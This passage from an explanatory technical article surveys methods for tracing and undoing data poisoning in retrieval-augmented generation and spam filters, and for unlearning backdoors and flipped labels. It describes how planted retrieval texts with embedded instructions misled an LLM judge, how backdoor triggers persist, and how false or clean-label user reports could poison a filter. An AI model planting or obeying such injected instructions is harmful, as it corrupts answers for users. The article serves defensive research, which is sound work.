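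Here a user report consists of the question and the wrong answer. Repair is much simpler than for a trained classifier, because deleting a document from the collection immediately removes its influence. The hard part is finding a handful of planted texts among millions.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that traces a reported wrong answer to the texts behind it by repeating the search that led to it. The system retrieves the five texts most similar to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to produce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It removes the texts that the model flags and searches again, until it has five texts that the model classifies as harmless.

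Suppose an attacker has planted five texts. The first search returns four of them and one harmless text. RAGForensics removes the four, and the second search returns the same harmless text, three new harmless ones and the last planted text. RAGForensics removes that one too, the third search returns five harmless texts, and the system stops. It has judged only ten different texts, however large the collection is.

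In tests with three attacks on three collections, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It also worked on planted texts that included a sentence presented as support for the correct answer.

To tell whether poisoning caused the error, RAGForensics removes the suspected texts and reruns the original question. If the system gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the language model's training. Deleting documents cannot correct that, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a text with the correct information.

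This test is sensible, but it shows only whether the documents or the model caused an error, not whether the error was an attack or an honest mistake. An old page that lists a company's former chief executive as the current one would support a wrong answer just as a planted text does. RAGForensics would presumably flag the page, and because removing it would change the answer, the error would look like an attack.

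### A score with three parts

Some of the same researchers soon found attacks that defeated RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it against four attacks that make a system refuse to answer a question. On two of the five text collections, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts. Across all five, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after RAGForensics had removed every text it flagged. The planted texts contained instructions for language models, and these instructions misled the model that RAGForensics used to judge the texts.

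Their newer system, RAGOrigin, first ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and works down the list in groups of five texts. It has the language model answer the question from each group alone, rather than judge the texts, and stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two do not, the search is limited to those 20 texts.

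RAGOrigin then measures three things about each of these texts:

- how similar the text is to the question, according to the system's own search method;
- how well a small language model can predict the wording of the question after reading the text;
- how probable the wrong answer becomes when the model has read the text and the question.

RAGOrigin converts each of the three values to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean, then averages the results to get the responsibility score. A planted text with converted values of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 would score 1.1. A harmless text that closely resembles the question but does not support the wrong answer might have values of 1.2, 0.5 and −1.4, and score only 0.1. RAGOrigin then splits the texts into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poison.

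In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, the method wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed less than 1% of planted ones. After it removed the flagged texts, no attack worked more than 1% of the time. Tracing an error took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, even in a collection of 8.8 million texts.

The sorting step always produces a higher group, even if nobody has planted anything, so RAGOrigin needs a separate check for whether an error came from poisoning. The main tests of both RAGOrigin and RAGForensics used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well behind the leading ones. A stronger judge might follow the planted instructions less often, which could narrow the gap between the two systems.

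### What happens when the report is false

RAGOrigin's threat model assumes that users report wrong answers honestly. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested noisy feedback and say that the system remained robust, but random mistakes do not target particular documents, as a malicious user could. UTrace makes a similar assumption, although Rose and colleagues warn that a malicious client could submit reports to incriminate an innocent data owner or to overload the service.

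Cao and colleagues, by contrast, expected some users to lie, so KARMA relies on a trusted reviewer. The tracing systems would benefit from the same arrangement, because they cannot detect a false report. If a RAG system correctly names the head of a company and a user reports the answer as wrong, the texts that best support the reported answer are the accurate ones. RAGForensics explicitly instructs its judge to ignore whether the answer is true, and RAGOrigin's score doesn't depend on it either. Both would probably recommend deleting the accurate texts.

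A reviewer would not stop the "false flag" attack that Shan and colleagues describe, in which the attacker crafts an input that the model really does misclassify but that makes the tracing system blame an innocent supplier. The reviewer would confirm the error because it is genuine. Shan and colleagues expect the attack to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they did not test it. They recommend that a person confirm the tracing result before anybody acts on it, and that the organisation keep reliable records of where its data came from.

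The reviewer's own mistakes also matter more here than they do for KARMA, because KARMA combines thousands of verdicts and a trace of a single error relies on just one. If 11% of the accepted reports are false, as in the earlier example, about one trace in nine will search for the cause of an error that never happened. A second person can check a reported email in two or three minutes, which is worth the time if the trace may end with an accusation.

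## Repairing the classifier and repeating the loop

Once the administrator knows which training samples caused the reported errors, they can correct the model in several ways. Some of these methods also work for errors that nobody caused on purpose. Users then keep receiving mail through the repaired filter, and their new reports show what the repair missed.

### Three tests of a repair

A good repair passes three tests:

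1. The filter classifies the verified errors correctly.
2. It also classifies similar emails correctly, including those that nobody reported.
3. It still classifies correctly the emails it got right before.

To check for similar errors, the administrator needs verified errors that the search did not use. One way to get them is to set aside a fifth of the verified errors before running KARMA, keeping each campaign whole.

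Unlearning researchers use similar measures. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), measures accuracy separately on the kind of input the bad data affected and on everything else. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), calls its two measures "healing" and "utility". Healing means that the model gives the corrupted samples their correct labels, so a model that used to call a cat a truck and now calls it a frog does not meet this standard.

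A repair can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while harming some users. Suppose a filter classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test emails correctly, and a repair corrects 700 errors but introduces 200 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the recipients of those 200 emails are worse off. If most of the 200 are legitimate messages that the filter now blocks, the repair may not be worth making.

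To check for this, the reviewer needs to read only the 900 emails on which the old and new filters disagree. With only two labels, exactly one filter is right about each of these emails. A random sample of 200 of them would give a fair estimate, with the new filter right on 156, give or take 12.

### Ways to repair a filter

| Repair | Are the reported errors gone? | Are similar errors gone? | Do correct verdicts survive? | Use when there is no attacker |
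|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override for one input | Yes | No | Yes | Stopgap for any error |
| Retraining or exact unlearning | Usually | If the cause set is nearly complete | Mostly, if few clean samples go | Honest labelling mistakes |
| Approximate unlearning | Often | Depends on the method and the attack | Often with some loss | Honest labelling mistakes |
| Relabelling | Usually | If the reviewer finds most wrong labels | Mostly | Honest labelling mistakes |
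| Adding data | If there is enough of it | If it is representative | Some may change | Missing data and drift |
| Editing the model | Usually | Sometimes | Hard to predict | Small, well-understood faults |

An override is a rule such as "always deliver mail from this sender". It takes only a minute to write, and for an urgent message like the blocked bid, that speed may matter more than anything else. But the filter will still block similar bids from other companies. The administrator also has to switch the override off when testing a later repair, because otherwise the error will seem fixed even if its cause remains.

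Editing means changing the model directly. In the invented filter from the first section, the administrator could set the spam score of "quorum" back to 0.09, but the dictionary emails would still be in the training set, and the next retraining would raise the score to 0.83 again. Approximate unlearning has the same weakness. Whatever the administrator does to the model, they also have to remove the poisoned samples from the stored training data.

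Relabelling a mislabelled sample is often better than deleting it. Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 80 of 5,000 training emails labelled spam and 40 of 5,000 labelled legitimate, but a crowd worker mislabelled 60 of the 80. The SpamBayes formula gives the word a raw spam score of 0.67. Deleting the 60 emails lowers the score to 0.34. Relabelling them lowers it to 0.17, because the filter also gains 60 legitimate emails containing the word.

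Relabelling does not work on dictionary emails, which already have the right label. Calling them legitimate would teach the filter that spam is harmless.

Missing data and drift call for new examples, and KARMA's output can still help in choosing them. Cao and colleagues suggest looking at the training samples KARMA flags and adding examples that would help the model tell those samples apart from the misclassified inputs. For instance, if KARMA flags genuine spam that imitates invoices, the filter probably needs more real invoices.

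Errors on borderline messages have no useful remedy, because adding or removing training samples will probably create as many errors as it fixes.

### Undoing wrong labels without retraining

A simple spam filter depends on its training data only through a few sums. Subtracting an example's contribution from those sums is fast and gives the same model as retraining without that example. Neural networks can't be reduced to sums this way, so most unlearning methods for them only approximate retraining.

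Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, tested how well such methods undo label poisoning when the defender knows every wrong label. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. The network was 87% accurate without poisoning, and the attack lowered its accuracy by 10% on average.

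Their quicker method changes the model's parameters in a single step:

new parameters = old parameters − τ × Σ [∇L(corrected sample) − ∇L(mislabelled sample)]

Here ∇L has the same meaning as in influence functions, and τ is the step size. The update makes the model fit the corrected labels better and the wrong ones worse. A slower version accounts for the rest of the training data by replacing τ with H⁻¹, also from influence functions.

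With 2,500 wrong labels, both versions brought accuracy close to its original level. So did fine-tuning, a short period of further training on the corrected data. With 10,000 wrong labels, a fifth of the training set, none of these methods could repair the model adequately.

Retraining from scratch on the corrected labels would have repaired the classifier, so only the shortcut updates failed under heavy poisoning. Retraining took over 15 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for the faster update and 21 for the slower one. An administrator with a model this small should retrain from scratch. The shortcuts matter for models that take days or weeks to train, but Warnecke and colleagues say theirs cannot handle changes to millions of samples.

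They also tested sharding, which splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' votes. To remove a bad sample, the administrator retrains only the model that used it. Sharding had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, though the number of wrong labels did not affect it, and it was no faster than ordinary retraining. With 20 parts, 150 bad samples scattered at random have about a 99% chance of reaching every part. An attack with thousands of poisoned samples would therefore require retraining every model, so sharding would save no time.

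Warnecke and colleagues judged the repairs only by accuracy on held-out pictures, which may overstate how well they worked. *MUBox* (2025) tested the same two types of repair, first-order and second-order updates, on a different network with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels. The updates raised the network's accuracy on test pictures, but the attack's success rate stayed high, meaning the network still made many of the mistakes the attacker wanted.

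A method that forgets ordinary data well may be a poor way to remove poison. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) provides another example. Its method changes the model only in directions that should have little effect on the data to be kept. Forgetting 500 ordinary pictures took 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 for retraining, and the test error was within 0.1 points of the retrained model's. For poisoned samples, Hoang and colleagues altered the method so that the model would confidently choose some label other than the poisoned one. However, the attack still worked in the label-flipping tests of *MUBox*.

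### Repair when some of the poison is still hidden

These tests assumed that the defender had found all the bad data. Goel and colleagues introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for the more realistic case in which the defender has found only some of it. They tested two kinds of bad data on CIFAR-10.

The backdoor test added a small white patch to the corner of 500 of the 50,000 training pictures and gave all 500 the same wrong label. The labelling-mistake test swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. In both tests, each repair method received a list of between 10% and 100% of the bad samples, and the model's recovery was then measured.

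Retraining without the known samples gradually reduced the confusion between cats and dogs as the known share grew. It had no effect on the backdoor until at least 80% of the poisoned pictures were known. At 80%, only 100 poisoned pictures remain, or 0.2% of the training set, so a very small number can be enough to keep a backdoor working.

Schoepf and colleagues explain the difference by how much the bad samples have in common, which they call regularity. The model learns a general rule from pictures with the same patch and the same label, and a few of them are enough for it to relearn that rule. Random wrong labels have no pattern, so the model memorises them one by one, and any that remain mostly affect only its predictions for those samples. A few bad samples left by a careless labeller are therefore probably less dangerous than a few left by a coordinated attack.

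One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did remove the backdoor when only 50 of the poisoned pictures (10%) were known. It calculates how important each parameter is for the known bad samples and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameter if the ratio of the first to the second is above a set threshold. This works on a backdoor because a few parameters connect the patch to the wrong label. Some had ratios of around 800, whereas no ratio exceeded 200 for the cats and dogs.

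The repair lowered accuracy on pictures without the patch by about 9 points from 90.5%, and by about 3 points from 73.8% on a similar collection with 100 classes. SSD also failed completely on the cats and dogs, presumably because no small group of parameters caused the confusion.

Results on medical scans were more encouraging for spam filters, because the scans, like emails, had only two possible labels. Another method, Scrub, pushes the model away from its current answers on the known bad samples. This identifies the right label when there are only two, but leaves nine candidates when there are ten. Scrub worked well on the scans even when much of the poison was unknown.

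### What reports could add to corrective unlearning

Goel and colleagues leave user feedback, such as errors reported after deployment, outside the scope of their work, but it might help developers choose the settings for SSD and similar methods. Choosing the settings that give the best overall accuracy can leave the backdoor in place. Goel and colleagues balanced overall accuracy against the share of known bad samples whose classification changed, because the correct labels might not be available. Verified user reports provide inputs of the affected kind with correct labels, so the administrator could directly measure how many of them the repaired classifier gets right.

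Goel and colleagues' experiments assume that the known bad samples are a random selection of all the bad samples, as they would be if a developer carefully inspected part of the training set. Samples traced from user reports are not random, and may all come from one of several batches of poisoned samples. The experiments also assume that every sample flagged as bad is bad, which would not be true of KARMA's cause set until a reviewer had checked it.

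### Newer methods

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD for removing backdoors. The method changes more and more of the model until accuracy on the known poison, measured against the attacker's labels, falls below a threshold. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for SSD. But Schoepf and colleagues later found that Potion fails badly on random wrong labels, because it relies on the bad information being stored in a small part of the network.

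Their own method, REM, tries to handle both cases. It adds new neurons to the network and removes what it can of the known corruption. It then trains on the remaining data while steering the hidden corruption into the new neurons, and switches those neurons off afterward. In tests on two datasets, with 10% to 100% of the bad samples known, REM was the only method that did well on all three of random wrong labels, swapped classes and backdoors. This would help an administrator who cannot tell what kind of corruption is behind the reports. Both datasets contained images, so it is unclear how well REM would work on email.

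Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, consider a developer who no longer has any of the training data. Their method, CUTS, needs only a description of the fault, which they say could come from incident reports. If users reported that spam reaches the inbox whenever it contains a certain odd phrase, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The administrator adds the phrase to some fresh spam and labels it legitimate.
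2. The administrator trains a copy of the model on these emails for a short time, which makes the fault worse.
3. CUTS compares the two models to see which parameters changed, and by how much.
4. It changes the original model in the opposite direction:

repaired = original − α × (worsened − original)

For example, one parameter might measure how strongly the phrase counts as evidence of legitimate mail. Its value is 2.0 in the original model and 2.5 in the worsened copy. With α = 4, the repaired value is 2.0 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so the phrase no longer has any effect. For backdoors, CUTS chooses the smallest α at which at most 1% of the deliberately corrupted inputs get the attacker's label.

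Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminated backdoors in image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. But the administrator has to recognise the trigger first. A reviewer who reads several reported emails may notice the phrase they share, but a single report could contain dozens of candidate phrases.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers have used "unlearning" for two separate problems and should state which one they are solving. The distinction matters to an administrator because, in the backdoor experiment, retraining without 400 of the 500 poisoned pictures perfectly undoes the effect of training on those 400, but the model still learns the trigger from the other 100.

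### Repairing in several rounds

An administrator does not have to find every misclassified email at once. Cao and colleagues tested this on one mislabelling attack by reducing the number of misclassified emails in the oracle dataset.

| Misclassified emails used | Poisoned emails found |
|---|---|
| All | 98.2% |
| A half | 98.0% |
| A third | 96.9% |
| A tenth | 83.2% |
| A tenth in each of three rounds | 98.2% |

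In the last test, they repaired the filter after each round and drew the next tenth from the errors it still made. This excluded errors that the first repair had corrected, so the new oracle dataset concentrated on the remaining poison.

Three rounds found 98.2% of the poison, which implies that the second and third each found about two thirds of what remained, on average. If they had matched the first round's rate of 83.2%, the total would have been 99.5%. The slowdown makes sense because scattered leftovers cause fewer errors and are harder to cluster. The result also matches what KARMA found in one round with all the errors, so the last 2% may be hard to find however many reports there are.

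The experiment supports repairing early instead of waiting for thousands of reports, but it tested only one attack and didn't add new poison between rounds. The mislabelling attacks caused about 12,700 to 21,900 errors in the mail used to build the oracle datasets, so even a tenth would be roughly 1,270 to 2,190 verified errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about a filter whose users send 40 reports a week.

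Cao and colleagues do not report how many clean emails KARMA removed over the three rounds. In a single round, it kept 90% of them, regardless of how many errors the oracle dataset contained. If every round removed a tenth of the remaining clean emails, only 73% would be left after three rounds. Repetition therefore makes the reviewer's check on the cause set more important, because without it the losses of clean emails can accumulate.

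### When to stop

Each of the rules for stopping the repair can fail. KARMA stops when accuracy on the oracle dataset reaches the administrator's target, or when no further removal raises that accuracy. The administrator ends the wider loop when users no longer report errors that the reviewer can confirm.

A target score such as 90% means something different in every round, because the administrator builds each new oracle dataset mainly from the current filter's errors. The filter therefore starts with a low score on that dataset even if it is now very good. It is better to set the target for a random sample of mail and to take a new sample after each round.

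If KARMA keeps removing training samples until no removal helps, it can remove too much, because some removals seem to help only by chance. Testing removals on fresh reports reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In an earlier example, 200 groups of training samples had no real connection to the errors, and each removal changed ten verdicts at random. About 75 of the removals seemed to help. If the administrator tested those 75 on a fresh set of reports of the same size, about 28 would seem to help again, and about 11 of those would also pass a third test.

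Requiring a larger improvement works better. If KARMA accepted a removal only when it corrected at least ten more errors than it created, the chance of accepting even one of the 200 useless removals would be about 18%. But KARMA would then also leave in small batches of poison that cause fewer than ten of the reported errors. The administrator could set those aside for the reviewer instead of unlearning them automatically.

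Cao and colleagues argue that KARMA causes no additional overfitting, because accuracy on separate emails recovered even without a reviewer's check. This is good evidence when an attack causes thousands of errors. But in later rounds, after most of the poisoned data has been removed, ordinary errors make up more of the oracle dataset, and removals that help only by chance are more likely to determine the result.

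A drop in user reports is also hard to interpret. If reports of missed spam fall from 40 a week to 20, the number of errors may have halved, or users may have become half as likely to report them. People who think nobody reads their reports may stop sending them. Those most affected by the errors may switch to another mail service, leaving the users for whom the filter works well.

Lain and colleagues found that employees did not tire of reporting. These employees could not easily switch mail services, though, so users of a public mail service may behave differently.

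An administrator can check for this by sending users a few harmless test messages that they ought to report. If users report 20% of the tests both before and after the repair, a fall in real reports probably means that the filter has improved. If the rate drops to 10% after the repair, the repair may have achieved nothing. The administrator can reasonably stop repeating the loop when reports are low, the reporting rate is steady, and a random sample of mail shows that accuracy is back to its old level.

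### Poisoning between rounds

Repeating the loop never fully repairs the filter if an attacker keeps adding poison. Suppose each round removes 83% of the poisoned emails, and the attacker adds 100 dictionary emails before the next. The number of poisoned emails settles at about 120 just before each repair and 20 just after. In the invented filter, the score of "quorum" would swing between 0.86 and 0.52, although its proper value is 0.09.

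If the administrator also blocks the source, three rounds reduce 100 poisoned emails to 17, then 3, then about one. The cause set is therefore valuable even after a successful repair, because administrators can use it to identify the crowd worker who supplied the wrong labels if they kept a record of who labelled what. Cao and colleagues suggest blocking that worker and using only labels from trusted ones. They acknowledge that attackers may take over new workers' accounts, but blocking at least gives them fewer opportunities.

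Blocking the source of poison in a spam trap is harder, because the attacker can send from new addresses. The administrator could stop using the traps that received the poison, or hold new messages from them until somebody has checked a sample.

KARMA's search can take days on a large training set, and an attacker can add more poison while it runs. The administrator can stop adding new mail to the training set until the repair is finished, but the filter won't learn from new kinds of spam during that time.

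### Training on the reports themselves

Skipping the search and adding reported emails to the training set with the users' labels would give an attacker more control than either of the routes that Cao and colleagues consider. Crowd workers control only the labels, and people who send email to a spam trap control only the content, but a user who sends himself an email and then reports it controls both.

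An attacker can also use this control to poison the legitimate side of the training data. Suppose "casino" occurs in 200 of 5,000 spam emails and 2 of 5,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a raw score of 0.99. The attacker sends his own accounts 300 emails containing the word and reports them all as "not spam". If the filter trains on them as legitimate mail, the score falls to 0.41, and "casino" becomes weak evidence that a message is legitimate.

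A reviewer would reject an attacker's reports if the emails were obviously spam. But the attacker could write a harmless newsletter about a hotel with a casino, and if the filter blocked it, the reviewer would rightly confirm that it was legitimate. The newsletter would still be clean-label poison, which is correctly labeled training data chosen to corrupt the filter. Even true reports can do harm if the attacker chooses them to change how much of each kind of mail the filter is trained on.

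Users who can withdraw their data can also slow down some unlearning methods. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users supply specially crafted training data and then ask the operator to remove it.

When a filter needs new training data, the administrator can use the reports to identify what kind of mail the existing data lacks, then collect examples from another source. If users report that the filter blocks invoices from a new supplier, for example, the accounts department can provide a few hundred invoices that it has already paid. An attacker would find it much harder to influence those invoices than to submit false reports.
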